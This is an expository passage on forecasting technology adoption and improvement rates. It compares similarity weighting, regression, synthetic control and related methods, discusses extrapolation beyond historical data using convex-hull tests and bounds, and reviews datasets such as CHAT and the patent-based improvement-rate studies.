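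The improvement is also hard to judge from the podcast. Lovallo says he offered to cut a studio head's average error by 75%, and that the studio head had put that error at 100%. But the studio head's examples were films forecast to make $100 million that made $50 million or $150 million, which are errors of 100% and 33% relative to what the films made. The fair comparison is with the regressions in the 2012 study, and the podcast gives no error for those.

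Film revenue is unusually difficult to use for such tests. De Vany and Walls, in *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry*, studied more than 2,000 films and found that revenues follow a distribution with infinite variance, in which rare blockbusters dominate the average. Adding one film that earned $1 billion to 40 films that averaged $50 million raises the average to $73 million. A method can therefore win a small test through luck with a single film, especially if the test is scored on squared errors in dollars. A forecaster can reduce the problem by predicting the logarithm of revenue or using the median of similar films.

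Machine learning can also improve on a standard film regression by finding combinations that the analyst did not specify, such as a large budget helping an action film more than a drama. Chao, Kim and Li (2025), in *Copycat vs. Original*, trained a neural network to connect the keywords that viewers use for a film with the images on its poster, and report that this reduced prediction error by 14.5%. Like Lovallo and his co-authors, they used similarity as an attribute within a larger model. They measured how closely each film resembled recent hits and found that films with a closer resemblance tended to earn more.

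### Analogies for conflicts

People can judge similarity without a table of attributes. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions made in eight conflicts. In the structured method, each expert listed past conflicts that resembled the new one, rated how similar each was, and matched its outcome to a possible outcome of the new conflict. An administrator then worked out the forecast, so the expert could not adjust it to fit a hunch.

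Experts who didn't use the method were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Experts who used it were right 46% of the time, rising to 60% among those who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

Eight conflicts is a small sample, however many experts took part. If each conflict received the same number of forecasts, changing every forecast for one conflict from wrong to right would add 12.5 percentage points, nearly the whole 14-point improvement. Even a useless method would come out ahead in at least six of eight conflicts about one time in seven by chance. The 60% figure is even harder to interpret, because experts with relevant experience might have done better than others even without a method, and analogies may come to mind more easily for conflicts that are easier to predict. Theising and colleagues add that experts who choose their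 own analogies tend to pick memorable ones, a criticism they also make of the film study.

The study compares structured analogies with unaided judgement, not with regression or a fixed reference class. It is evidence that recording and rating past cases helps experts, but it can't show that weighting those cases by similarity is better than counting them equally.

### Software projects

Research on software projects has a long record of direct comparisons between the two methods. To predict how many hours a project will take, managers can average the hours of similar finished projects, a method called analogy, or fit a regression on attributes such as program size and team experience. In 1997 Martin Shepperd and Chris Schofield compared analogy with stepwise regression, which adds and removes attributes automatically, on nine data sets with 275 projects in total. Analogy was more accurate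 on all nine.

Later studies did not confirm this. In 2005 Carolyn Mair and Shepperd reviewed 20 studies that had used both methods. About a quarter were inconclusive, and the rest favored each method about equally often. In an earlier simulation with Gada Kadoda, Shepperd found that the best method depended on the data. When the relation between attributes and hours was complicated, the results also varied with which projects were in the sample.

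Part of the confusion comes from how researchers measured error. Many used the average of

|actual hours − estimated hours| / actual hours.

On this measure, an estimate that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100%, but one that is too high can be wrong by any amount. Suppose a project is equally likely to take 50 or 200 hours. An estimate of 125 hours, the average, has an expected error of 94%. An estimate of 50 hours has an expected error of 38%, although it is far too low half the time. In 2003 Tron Foss and colleagues showed in simulations that a model that underestimates can beat a better one on this measure. Some of the reported wins for either method may therefore reflect a tendency to guess low.

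### Pretrained models for small tables

TabPFN, a newer kind of model that Noah Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2025, makes the distinction between similarity weighting and regression less clear. It is a neural network that they trained on millions of artificial tables. A forecaster gives it her table of past cases and the target, and it returns a forecast without further fitting. The network weights past cases by how well they match the target, much like similarity weighting, but its training determined what counts as a match. It can also follow a slope, as regression does.

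On tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN usually beat the leading machine-learning methods. When predicting categories, it did better in about three seconds than a combination of the strongest other methods did after four hours of tuning. A forecaster with several hundred comparable cases should now include a model of this kind among the methods she compares.

It is much less clear that such a model would help with six technologies, or even thirty. Most of the tables in its tests had hundreds or thousands of rows, and TabPFN-2.5, a successor released later in 2025, extended the range to 50,000. With very few cases, the forecast depends heavily on which relations were common in the artificial tables, and nobody knows whether the spread of technologies follows similar relations. The tests also usually divided each table at random, so the model could learn from cases from the same period as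 those it had to forecast. In 2024 Ivan Rubachev and colleagues found that the ranking of machine-learning methods for tables changed when they trained the methods on earlier cases and tested them on later ones, as real forecasting requires.

### When each method does better

The number of cases needed depends on how much the method assumes. If the relation between attributes and outcome is a straight line, a regression needs about four times as many cases to halve its typical error. Similarity weighting doesn't assume a straight line, but its error falls more slowly as cases are added. For a smooth relation and a well-chosen bandwidth, its average squared error falls in proportion to n^(−4/(4 + d)), where n is the number of cases and d the number of attributes. Halving the typical error therefore takes about 8 times as many cases with two attributes and 128 times as many with ten. Similarity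 weighting can forecast better when there are thousands of cases and few attributes to match. A few dozen cases with several attributes favour a simple regression, or Dawes's equal weights if the forecaster knows whether each attribute raises or lowers the outcome.

For a curved relation, adding cases doesn't remove the error from fitting a straight line, so similarity weighting eventually becomes more accurate than the regression if the record keeps growing. If the relation jumps at a known point, for example because a law applies only to companies above a certain size, a fixed class with its boundary at that point can beat both methods. The forecaster can also give the regression a separate term for each side of the boundary.

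Irrelevant attributes harm similarity weighting more than regression. In a linear regression on 100 cases, each irrelevant attribute adds error equal to about 1% of the noise variance. In similarity weighting, an irrelevant attribute can make the best matches seem less similar to the target and worse ones more similar, as probably happened when Theising matched companies on the long list. Where no recorded attribute predicts the outcome, a single broad class is no less accurate and is the easiest to explain.

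All these methods forecast less accurately when the relation between case attributes and outcomes changes over time. Discarding old cases only partly helps, because it leaves fewer to learn from. The sales tests give no general rule for how far back to go. The best classes based on margin changes used 30 years of records, but the best size classes used only five years for all horizons except the longest.

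A historian of technology could test the methods herself by fitting each to older technologies and forecasting newer ones, though the results would be weak evidence about a target unlike anything in the record. With 30 technologies, she might keep the ten newest for testing. Suppose one method is right 80% of the time in the long run and another 60%, and their errors are unrelated. The worse method would do at least as well as the better one in 22% of such ten-case tests.

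## What each method does with a case outside the historical range

Gilboa and colleagues give an example in which similarity weighting fails. Suppose an event happened in 10% of past cases with an attribute value of 1, 20% of those with a value of 2, 30% at 3 and 40% at 4, and the target has a value of 5. Most people would follow the trend and forecast 50%. With equal numbers of cases at each value and weights of e^(−distance), the similarity-weighted forecast is 35%. A narrower bandwidth puts more weight on the cases at 4, which moves the forecast toward 40% but never above it, because an average with non-negative weights can't exceed the largest number in it.

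A regression can extend the trend beyond the historical range, but the forecaster has to choose the shape of the curve. A straight line fits the four recorded frequencies perfectly and gives 50% at 5 and 100% at 10, but it can't be the right shape everywhere because it gives 110% at 11. A logistic curve fitted to the same frequencies gives 55% at 5 and 95% at 10.

Gilboa and colleagues suggest extending their formula so that each past case also supports any rule it nearly satisfies, such as a rising trend. The forecaster would have to limit which rules she considers, to avoid overfitting.

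### A technology cheaper and broader than any before it

The six invented technologies score from 2 to 9 for cost and from 2 to 8 for breadth. Suppose the target now costs nothing to install and has the widest possible range of uses, so it scores 0 for cost and 10 for breadth.

Similarity weighting forecasts that half of firms will use the target technology after 10.8 years. Technology A, the closest case, took 10 years and has 87% of the weight. B has most of the rest. The forecast is therefore longer than A's time, although the target is both cheaper and broader than A. The weights add up to only 0.068, compared with 0.722 for the original target at (3, 7). The formula divides by this total, so the forecast doesn't show whether the nearest case is close or distant.

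Synthetic control can't match the target because no mixture of the six technologies has an average cost below 2. The closest match is technology A alone, which gives an estimate of 10 years. Abadie would advise stopping there because the match is poor.

Linear regression gives −0.4 years, the negative forecast mentioned earlier, because some of its weights are negative. For this target, A, B, C and D together contribute 24.7 years, and the calculation subtracts 24% of E's time and 42% of F's, a total of 25.1 years. The usual 95% range, −8.2 to 7.3 years, is only a quarter wider than the range for the original target because the calculation assumes a linear relationship.

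Fitting the logarithm of the years avoids the negative forecast and gives 7.3 years. In this version, each point of cost lengthens the time by about 17%, and each point of breadth shortens it by about 4%. The two regressions fit the six past technologies about equally well, with typical errors of 1.2 years for the straight line and 1.1 for the logarithmic version. Both gave 13.3 years for the original target, but their forecasts for this case are almost eight years apart. Taking logarithms doesn't help the averaging methods. Similarity weighting still gives 10.7 years, and synthetic control still gives 10.

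A Gaussian process behaves differently from all of these. The forecaster starts with a prior, which is an expected outcome for every point in attribute space and a range around it. The past cases then pull the forecast away from the prior in their own neighbourhood:

forecast = m + a₁ × s₁ + a₂ × s₂ + … + aₙ × sₙ

Here m is the prior mean, each s is a past case's similarity to the target, and the a's are set so that the forecasts for the past cases match their outcomes. Unlike similarity weighting, the formula doesn't divide by the total similarity, so the forecast approaches m when the target is far from every past case and all the s's are close to zero. With the six technologies' average of 23.7 years as the prior mean and e^(−distance) as the similarity, the forecast for the new target is 22.9 years, and the range around it is almost as wide as before the forecaster saw any cases.

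The wide range is an advantage over similarity weighting, which provides no such warning. But 22.9 years is a strange forecast for a technology cheaper and broader than one that took 10 years. A wider bandwidth would give A more weight, and a forecaster who used the regression line as her prior mean would get about −0.4 years again. Either way, the forecast for a case far from the historical record depends mostly on what she assumed before looking at that record.

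Augmented synthetic control, which Eli Ben-Michael, Avi Feller and Jesse Rothstein published in 2021, corrects the forecast when the composite doesn't match the target. It takes the composite's outcome and adds a regression's forecast for the target minus its forecast for the composite. The regression gives −0.4 years for the target and 8.7 for A, so the corrected forecast is 10 − 9.1, or 0.9 years. Ben-Michael and his co-authors penalize large slopes in the regression, which limits how far the method extrapolates. A penalty that halved both slopes would halve the correction and give 5.4 years.

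| Method | Original target (3, 7) | New target (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity weighting | 14.3 years | 10.8 years |
| Synthetic control | 13.9 | 10.0 |
| Linear regression | 13.3 | −0.4 |
| Regression on the logarithm of years | 13.3 | 7.3 |
| Gaussian process with a prior mean of 23.7 | 17.8 | 22.9 |
| Augmented synthetic control, no penalty | 13.9 | 0.9 |

The forecasts for the original target span 4.5 years, and those for the new one span 23.

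### The convex-hull test

*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) uses the term "model dependence" for the spread between the predictions of plausible models. In one example, a linear model estimates that an extra year of education raises a person's income by $1,000 a year. The same model implies that 50 extra years would raise it by $50,000 a year. The software calculates both answers the same way, and no standard error or measure of fit shows where the answers stop being sensible.

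They prove that the room for disagreement grows with distance. Take two models that give about the same forecast at a point x* where there is plenty of data. Suppose the first never changes by more than L₁ per unit of distance, and the second by no more than L₂. At a target x, their forecasts can differ by at most

(L₁ + L₂) × distance from x* to x.

The straight-line and logarithmic regressions agree at (3, 7). At (0, 10), the upper bound from this formula on their difference is 23.5 years, and the actual difference is 7.8 years. Because this is only an upper bound, two models can still agree far from the historical cases, but their agreement isn't guaranteed.

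King and Zeng also test whether a target requires extrapolation by checking whether it lies outside the convex hull of the past cases. If it lies inside, it requires interpolation. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of the past cases, with non-negative weights that sum to one. With two attributes, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the cases.

Drawing the hull becomes impractical with many attributes, because the number of faces can be on the order of n^(k/2) for n cases and k attributes. With 100 cases and 10 attributes, that is 10 billion. King and Zeng instead use standard linear programming, which takes seconds, to look for non-negative weights that sum to one and reproduce the target's value on every attribute. The original target is inside the hull, because the mixture of A, B and D from the synthetic control example matches it exactly. No such weights exist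 for (0, 10), so it is outside.

The test doesn't use the outcome, so one check covers every outcome a researcher might study. King and Zeng applied it to the effect of democracy, a common question in political science. Their data described countries by regime type, trade openness, infant mortality, military share of the population, population density and the effectiveness of the legislature. They changed each country's regime on paper, kept its other attributes, and checked whether the imagined country was inside the hull. An autocratic Poland in 1990 was inside, because the record contains autocracies that resembled Poland in other ways, but an autocratic Canada in 1996 was outside.

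| Imagined change | Countries in a given year | Inside the hull | Average share of the record nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full democracy to autocracy | 1,775 | 53.1% | 5.5% |
| Autocracy to full democracy | 4,039 | 17.6% | 2.4% |
| Partial democracy to autocracy | 1,376 | 80.5% | 12.3% |
| Autocracy to partial democracy | 4,039 | 61.8% | 4.2% |

Only 28.4% of the 5,814 imagined switches between full democracy and autocracy were inside the historical range. A regression on all the data would still have given an estimate for every one. King and Zeng found 20 recent articles that used similar attributes, and they inferred that the same problem probably affects much of the field. To be certain, they would have had to repeat the test on each article's data.

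A well-known study of peacekeeping did even worse on the test. In 2000, Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis concluded from 124 civil wars that United Nations operations make lasting peace more likely. Switching whether the UN intervened puts every one of those wars outside the hull. The conclusion could still be right, but it depends heavily on the form of the regression.

A forecast can be poor even when the target is inside the hull, because there may be no similar past case. If all past technologies were either very cheap or very expensive, one of middling cost would be inside the hull but unlike any of them. A single extreme case can also greatly enlarge the hull. King and Zeng therefore recommend a second measure, shown in the last column of the table. They express the difference between the target and each past case on each attribute as a share of that attribute's range, average these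 shares, and count the past cases within about 10%. The average difference is 8% between the original target and its closest case, B, and 31% between the new target and its closest case, A.

### When there are many attributes

As the list of attributes grows, nearly every new case fails the hull test, including ordinary ones. To pass, a case must at least fall within the recorded range on every attribute. If it comes from the same source as 30 past cases, it has a 2 in 31 chance of falling outside the range on any given attribute. With ten unrelated attributes, it will fall outside at least one range about half the time. The hull test also excludes unusual combinations of values within those ranges, so even more cases fail.

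As the number of attributes grows, even a case at the exact centre of the distribution is likely to fall outside the hull of the historical cases. J. G. Wendel's 1962 formula gives the chance that the hull of a random set of points includes the centre of their distribution, provided the distribution is symmetric. With 30 cases, the chance is 97% for 10 attributes, 50% for 15 and 3% for 20. A historian who codes 30 technologies on 20 attributes can therefore expect any new technology to be outside the hull, however ordinary it is.

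Sambanis, whose own study had failed the test, made this objection with Alexander Michaelides in 2009. They simulated data in which the regression was correct everywhere, so extrapolation did no harm. When there were few cases for each attribute, the test still gave warnings, and they concluded that it was too severe for many political data sets. King and Zeng replied in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* that researchers usually don't know the correct form of the regression, and that the check is meant to avoid assuming it.

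A simulation that uses the correct regression can't show that extrapolation is safe when the correct regression is unknown. But checking whether a new case falls inside the convex hull of past cases doesn't help identify which forecasts to distrust if nearly every case falls outside it. In 2021 Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued that new cases almost never fall inside the hull once there are more than about 100 attributes. Image-recognition systems use far more than that and still classify new pictures well, so being outside the hull doesn't by itself make a forecast bad.

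The test is still useful for a short list of attributes that the forecaster has good reason to think matter. It also helps to compare how far the target is outside the hull with how far past cases were outside the hull of the others. Technology A is 2.2 points outside the hull of the other five, and the new target is 2.8 points outside the hull of all six, so it is only slightly more extreme than A was. For targets with many attributes, this comparison is more informative than just knowing whether the target is outside the hull.

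### What a forecaster must assume

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, sort the assumptions that make extrapolation possible into three groups. A forecaster can assume that one equation, such as a straight line, holds everywhere. She can assume that a general property of the relationship continues beyond the historical data, for example that it keeps rising or repeats every year. Or she can rely on a known mechanism, as engineers do when they use a gravitational constant measured in a laboratory to calculate the energy needed to launch a rocket.

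Pfister and Bühlmann's own condition belongs to the second group. They assume that, in any given direction, the slope of the relation outside the record stays between the smallest and largest slopes inside it. In the example from Gilboa and colleagues, the frequency always rises by 10 percentage points per step, so at a value of 5 it must be exactly 50%. Suppose the recorded frequencies had instead been 10%, 15%, 30% and 40%, with the frequency changing at a constant rate between recorded values. The smallest rise would be 5 points per step and the largest 15, so the frequency would be between 45% and 55% at a value of 5, and between 60% and 100% at 8.

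If the forecaster needs a single number, the midpoint of the bounds gives the smallest worst-case squared error. Pfister and Bühlmann also compute a score by dividing the width of the bounds by the typical size of the noise. A score above 1 means that uncertainty from extrapolation may exceed the ordinary noise in the outcome. Unlike the convex-hull test, this score takes the outcome into account. If only cost affects adoption, a technology whose cost is within the historical range but whose breadth is not has a score of zero, even though it is outside the hull.

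Two simulated data sets illustrate the method. A straight line fits both equally well, with typical errors of 0.31 and 0.30, but it extrapolates well in only one of them. The method's bounds stay narrow in that one and widen in the other, where the slope varies within the record. The bounds are reliable only if the method's assumption holds, and it would fail for a technology that spreads slowly until it becomes free and then spreads very fast.

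Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, ask how much two relations can differ outside the historical range if they agree perfectly inside it. Two straight lines can't differ at all. If the forecaster knows only that neither relation is steeper than L, they can differ by up to 2Lδ at a distance of δ from the range. If she knows only that both always rise or always fall, the difference has no limit.

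For the target at (0, 10), δ is 2.8, the distance to A. The fitted line changes by 3.4 years per point in its steepest direction. If the true slope is never steeper than that, then, ignoring chance, the target's time is within 9.6 years of A's, or between 0.4 and 19.6 years. This range is wide, but it requires a much weaker assumption than assuming a straight line.

Popular machine-learning methods also make assumptions, which users may not notice, about cases outside the historical range. Shen and Meinshausen point out that tree-based methods, such as random forests, usually forecast a constant there, much as similarity weighting does. Neural networks can fit the historical record almost perfectly, but their forecasts outside its range can go in any direction.

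Their own method gets more information from the spread of past outcomes. Most regressions treat noise as something added to the outcome after the attributes have had their effect. Shen and Meinshausen instead suppose that the noise acts on the attribute first:

outcome = g(attribute + noise)

A technology with a recorded cost of 5 might have hidden expenses that make it behave like one with a cost of 7. The spread of adoption times at a cost of 5 then contains information about adoption times at 7, even if no technology in the record costs that much. Suppose adoption time is a function g of recorded cost plus random noise, where the noise represents the hidden expenses. If g is smooth and always rises or always falls, and the noise can be of any size, the full distribution of outcomes within the record provably determines the outcomes beyond it. If the noise has a maximum size, the record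 is informative only up to that distance beyond its edge. If the noise is added to the outcome instead, the same assumptions about g put no limit on the error in predictions beyond the record.

In one test, the model was fitted to the quarter of air-pollution readings with the least hydrocarbon, then used to predict nitrogen oxides from hydrocarbons in the rest. Its forecasts stayed accurate for some distance beyond the fitted range, while those of ordinary neural networks of the same design scattered widely. The method needs enough cases to estimate a whole distribution of outcomes, which a historian with six or even thirty technologies doesn't have.

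In 2024 Gloria Buriticá and Sebastian Engelke proposed another assumption, based on the statistics of extreme events. They rescale attributes and outcomes according to how rare each value is, then assume that the relation between them takes a simple form near the edge of the record. The assumption covers many common relations, but checking it requires a good number of extreme cases.

### Three ways for a case to be new

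The technology at (0, 10) is new because its values lie beyond the range of the record. The forecaster at least knows how adoption time changed with cost between 2 and 9, but she has to judge whether it keeps changing in the same way below 2. Assuming that it does is easier to defend for a cost of 1 than for a cost of 0, since adopting a free technology may not require anyone to approve a purchase.

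In other cases, each value is within the recorded range but the combination is unfamiliar. For example, the technology from earlier that would require a lot of reorganisation has a cost of 3, a breadth of 7 and a reorganisation score of 6. Every mixture of past technologies with a cost of 3 and a breadth of 7 has a reorganisation score of about 2, so this technology is far outside the hull.

Regression has trouble with this target because cost and reorganisation rose together in the historical cases. The forecast is 13.3 years using cost alone and 28.9 years using reorganisation alone. Using cost, breadth and reorganisation together, it is −0.5 years, because the fitted equation implies that more reorganisation speeds up adoption. The odd coefficient on reorganisation comes from tiny departures from this joint rise among six cases.

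More cases would help, especially a few technologies that were cheap but disruptive. In 2022 Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma worked out conditions under which a model can predict outcomes for new combinations of attributes. Each attribute must have a separate effect, which need not be linear, and the effects must add up. The attributes must also vary independently enough in the record for their effects to be separated. The six technologies fail this second requirement, and a forecaster would have to argue for the first, which might fail if, for example, reorganisation matters much more when a technology is also expensive.

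The third possibility is that the target has a relevant attribute that never varied in the record. Suppose firms need a government licence to use the new technology, and none of the six past technologies required one. Let the licence attribute be 1 if firms need a licence and 0 if they don't, and suppose that

years = a + b₁ × cost + b₂ × breadth + c × licence + error.

The licence term is zero for all six past technologies whatever the value of c, so the equation fits them equally well with c at −5, 0 or 15. But the forecast for a licensed technology at (3, 7) is 8.3, 13.3 or 28.3 years respectively.

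This problem also affects nonlinear methods. Licences could delay adoption by 15 years or have no effect, and the record of unlicensed technologies could be identical in either case. A method that uses only this record must give the same forecast for a licensed technology in both cases, so it can't be right in both. Changing the metric, equation or donor pool wouldn't solve this, and neither would adding more unlicensed technologies.

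Each method still produces a forecast. Regression software usually drops an attribute that never varied, and a penalty on large coefficients sets its effect to zero. In similarity weighting with city-block distance, the licence shrinks every weight by the same proportion, which cancels out when the formula divides by the total. In synthetic control, the licence adds the same mismatch to every mixture, so it doesn't affect which mixture is best. All of these forecasts therefore assume that licences make no difference. Cross-validation can't test this assumption, because none of the left-out technologies needed a licence either. A Bayesian can start with a range of beliefs about c, but if these don't depend on her beliefs about cost and breadth, the record won't change them.

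To estimate the effect of a licence, the forecaster needs information from elsewhere. She might use a record in which the attribute did vary, such as medicines that countries approved at different times, and argue that licences work similarly for technologies. Or she could express the licence in terms of another attribute that did vary among her cases. If a licence matters only because it takes money and staff time, she might treat it as two extra points of cost, which would put the target at (5, 7), inside the hull, with a regression forecast of 19.3 years. That causal assumption would be wrong if the government refused most applications. Forecasters face the same difficulty with advanced AI wherever it can do something no earlier technology could.

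### What a forecaster can still report

King and Zeng advise researchers who can't change the question or collect better data to report how much the answer depends on the model. For the target at (0, 10), that means publishing forecasts from several methods with the assumption behind each. The forecaster should also state that the target's cost is 2 points below the lowest in the record and its breadth 2 points above the highest, because readers couldn't tell this from "10.8 years" alone.

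She can often narrow the range with an assumption most people would accept. If lower cost and wider use never slow adoption, the new technology should take no longer than A did, so its time is between zero and about 10 years. This rules out the Gaussian process's 22.9 years, and similarity weighting's 10.8 is probably too high. She should allow some margin above 10, because A may have spread unusually fast by luck.

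A less precise question may also be easier to answer confidently. The methods disagree about whether the new technology will take one year or ten to reach half of firms, but anyone who accepts the assumption about cost and breadth can be fairly confident that it will do so within 20 years. An investor who only needs the 20-year forecast can ignore most of the disagreement.

The forecaster can also test each method on past cases at the edge of the record. If she leaves out A and forecasts it from the other five technologies, similarity weighting gives 16.4 years, the straight line 7.4 and the logarithmic regression 11.9, compared with the actual 10. This favours regression over similarity weighting for cheap, broad technologies, and suggests that the true figure may lie between the two regression forecasts. One case is weak evidence, but it tests the kind of forecast she has to make, whereas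 ordinary cross-validation mixes such cases with easier ones.

If an attribute never varied in the historical cases, a forecaster can report how large its effect would have to be to change the conclusion. Without a licence, the regression forecast at (3, 7) is 13.3 years, so half of firms should use the technology within 20 years unless the licence adds more than about 6.7 years. Someone who knows how long regulators take can then judge whether a delay of that length is likely, which is much easier than estimating how long adoption will take.

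## Which attributes of past technologies have been recorded and what they predict

For each of the six hypothetical technologies, the forecaster had two attributes and the number of years until half of firms used it. Real records are rarely this complete. Some cover how widely countries used a technology and others cover how fast its performance improved, but few include attributes coded before the outcome was known.

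### Adoption in 161 countries

*The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) describes one of the largest records of technology adoption, with yearly series for about 104 technologies in 161 countries. The series start around 1800 for the oldest technologies and end in 2003. Healthcare has 44 of the technologies and tourism has two.

Most of the series count machines, such as tractors, or output, such as tons of steel from one kind of furnace. Few give the share of potential users who had adopted the technology, because that requires data on individual firms or households. So the dataset usually can't show when half of firms used a technology. Comin and Hobijn suggest instead measuring a usage lag, which is how many years ago the United States last used the technology as intensively as a given country does now.

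The dataset also records each country's income, school enrolment and population, which can help predict where a technology will spread first. To predict which technologies will spread fastest, a forecaster would have to code each technology's cost and breadth herself. The railway would still count as only one case in that analysis, even though the dataset covers 161 countries.

A technology's year of invention is an easy attribute to find. In 2010 Comin and Hobijn estimated that countries had adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. Some of that trend may be due to when the data end. In data that stop in 2003, a technology invented in 1980 can't have a recorded lag of more than 23 years, even if some countries take longer to adopt it.

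An attribute that predicts a technology's early arrival may be a poor predictor of its later use. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri 2022) finds that differences in adoption lags account for much of the divergence in countries' incomes in the nineteenth century, while differences in intensity of use account for the divergence in the twentieth.

### Thirty performance curves

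Engineers have kept better records of how fast technologies improve. They usually fit an exponential curve,

performance in year t = performance in year 0 × e^(kt),

where k is the yearly improvement rate. At k = 0.15, performance doubles about every 4.6 years.

*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) gives the improvement rate, k, for 30 technologies, ranging from 0.012 for hybrid corn to 0.65 for optical communication. Each series has between 5 and 35 data points, and the earliest begins in 1858. The paper calculates the rates only from record-breaking performances, and uses only those since 1976 where a series is long enough.

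The choice of performance measure affects these rates. The measure for capacitors is energy stored per kilogram. The measure for 3D printing combines printing speed, build volume, layer thickness, machine size and cost, and the rate for a combined measure is the sum of the rates for its parts. Five separate improvements of about 0.075 a year would give 3D printing's k of 0.38. Some of the apparent difference between technologies may therefore come from how many quantities each measure multiplies together.

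### Predicting improvement from patents

*Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) matched 28 of these technologies with their American patents and tested ten attributes of the patents. The best single predictor was the average number of citations a patent received within three years, which had a correlation of 0.76 with k. Technologies with newer patents also improved faster (a correlation of 0.54), and a regression on these two attributes explained 64% of the variation in k.

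Some attributes that sound important were weak predictors. The number of patents, a rough measure of effort, had a correlation of 0.33, and the share of citations to scientific literature had a correlation of 0.20. Neither was statistically significant. With only 28 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 0.20 runs from −0.19 to 0.53, which is too wide to show that science doesn't matter.

Citations take time to accumulate, which makes them less useful for forecasting. *Early identification of important patents through network centrality* (Mariani, Medo and Lafond, 2018) reports that patents gather citations much more slowly than scientific papers, so important patents are harder to recognise early.

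Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, found a predictor that relies less on later events. Their measure of a patent's centrality counts the pairs of earlier and later patents linked by a chain of citations running through it. They compare each patent's count with its count in randomly rewired networks, and convert the result to a rank between 0 and 1. A technology's score is the average centrality of the patents that its own patents cite, measured the year before. They chose among the candidate predictors by repeatedly fitting a regression to a random half of the 30 technologies and testing it on the other half.

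Centrality explained 64% of the variation in the logarithm of improvement rates. With 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 38% to 81%. The published figures imply that a technology with a centrality score 0.1 higher has an estimated improvement rate about 85% higher.

Individual estimates are much less certain than the fit suggests. Triulzi and Magee's estimate for semiconductor memory is 0.45, close to the observed 0.43, but theirs for hybrid corn is four times too high. Of the 30 estimates, 21 are within a factor of two of the observed rate. If the errors are normal on the logarithmic scale, a central estimate of 0.15 has a 95% range from about 0.04 to 0.53, which means performance could take anywhere from 16 months to 16 years to double.

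These figures can also be used to compare how fixed classes, near neighbours and regression perform on real technologies. In the table, each method predicts the logarithm of one technology's k from the other 29. The right-hand column gives the factor by which a typical forecast is off.

| Forecast based on | Typical error |
|---|---|
| All other technologies, counted equally | 2.7 times |
| Two fixed classes: eight technologies that store, send or process information, and the rest | 2.4 times |
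| The same two classes, with cameras, CT, MRI and genome sequencing moved to the information class | 2.1 times |
| The five technologies closest in centrality | 2.0 times |
| Regression on centrality | 1.9 times |

Patent centrality clearly improves prediction, but the small difference between neighbours and regression could be due to chance. A fixed class that needs no patent data does almost as well if it includes medical scanners. But anyone who defines the class now already knows that scanners improved quickly. The regression also benefits from hindsight, because Triulzi and colleagues chose centrality after comparing many predictors on these same 30 technologies.

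Electronic computation has the highest centrality of the 30 technologies, at 0.78, and the next highest is 0.68. The forecast from its five nearest neighbours is 0.38, close to the observed rate of 0.33, while the regression, which has to extrapolate beyond the range of the other 29, gives 1.02. The regression did better at the slow end, where its forecast for hybrid corn was 0.05 and the forecast from neighbours was 0.07, though both were far above the actual 0.012.

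*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) applied the regression to 1,757 technologies that together cover nearly all American patents. The estimates range from about 2% a year to more than 200%, and most of the fastest technologies are software. None of the 30 technologies used to fit the regression was software or improved by more than 65% a year. The highest estimates are therefore extrapolations, not measurements, and they may be too high, since the regression overestimated the rate for electronic computation threefold. They may still rank technologies correctly.

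A better test is to forecast years not used to fit the model. In *Technological Interdependencies Predict Innovation Dynamics*, Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) modelled a technology's rate of innovation as depending on the rates of the technologies it relies on. Their model forecast later years of American patent data better than models that treated each technology separately. However, it predicts patenting, which can grow quickly without much improvement in what users get.

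### Small units and large ones

Energy researchers have studied a simpler attribute, the size of a single unit, which ranges from mass-produced solar panels to nuclear power stations that take years to build. In 2020 Charlie Wilson and his co-authors compared energy technologies across this range. Those with smaller, cheaper units tended to spread faster and to have higher learning rates, meaning that their costs fell by a larger percentage each time cumulative production doubled.

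One would expect this because a manufacturer of small units gets more chances to correct mistakes, and a buyer risks less money on each one. A forecaster can also record unit size before a technology succeeds, which is harder with breadth of use.

Later in 2020 Bart Sweerts and his colleagues also found higher learning rates among energy technologies with smaller units. This supports the earlier result for learning, but not fully independently, because researchers in this field share many of the same published cost histories. Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt proposed that design complexity and the need for customisation at each site explain why some energy technologies have higher learning rates than others. Small units are usually simple and standardised, so the explanations based on size and on these attributes are hard to tell apart from past cases. They would give different forecasts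 for a small device that needed custom installation in every building.

### Sudden jumps

A forecaster may care more about whether a technology will suddenly leap ahead than about its average rate of improvement. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for such leaps in 38 trends, including bridge spans, explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measures each leap in years of progress at the previous rate. If performance had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that is 100 years of progress in five, or a leap of 95 years.

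Twenty of the 38 trends jumped ahead by at least ten years at some point. Twelve had a jump of more than a century that also clearly broke from the earlier trend. The researchers divided the trends by what they measured. A "feature" is a desirable property that isn't the whole purpose of the product, such as the size of a ship. A "performance proxy" is closer to that purpose, such as cotton ginned per person per day.

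| What the trend measures | Trends | With a jump of at least 10 years | With a jump of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

A plausible reason for the difference is that one rich customer can pay for an enormous ship or tower, while giving most users more of what they want takes many improvements at once. But at least 37 of the 88 jumps come from only six trends, two in ship size and four in the height of structures, so the pattern is based on fewer histories than it appears from the table.

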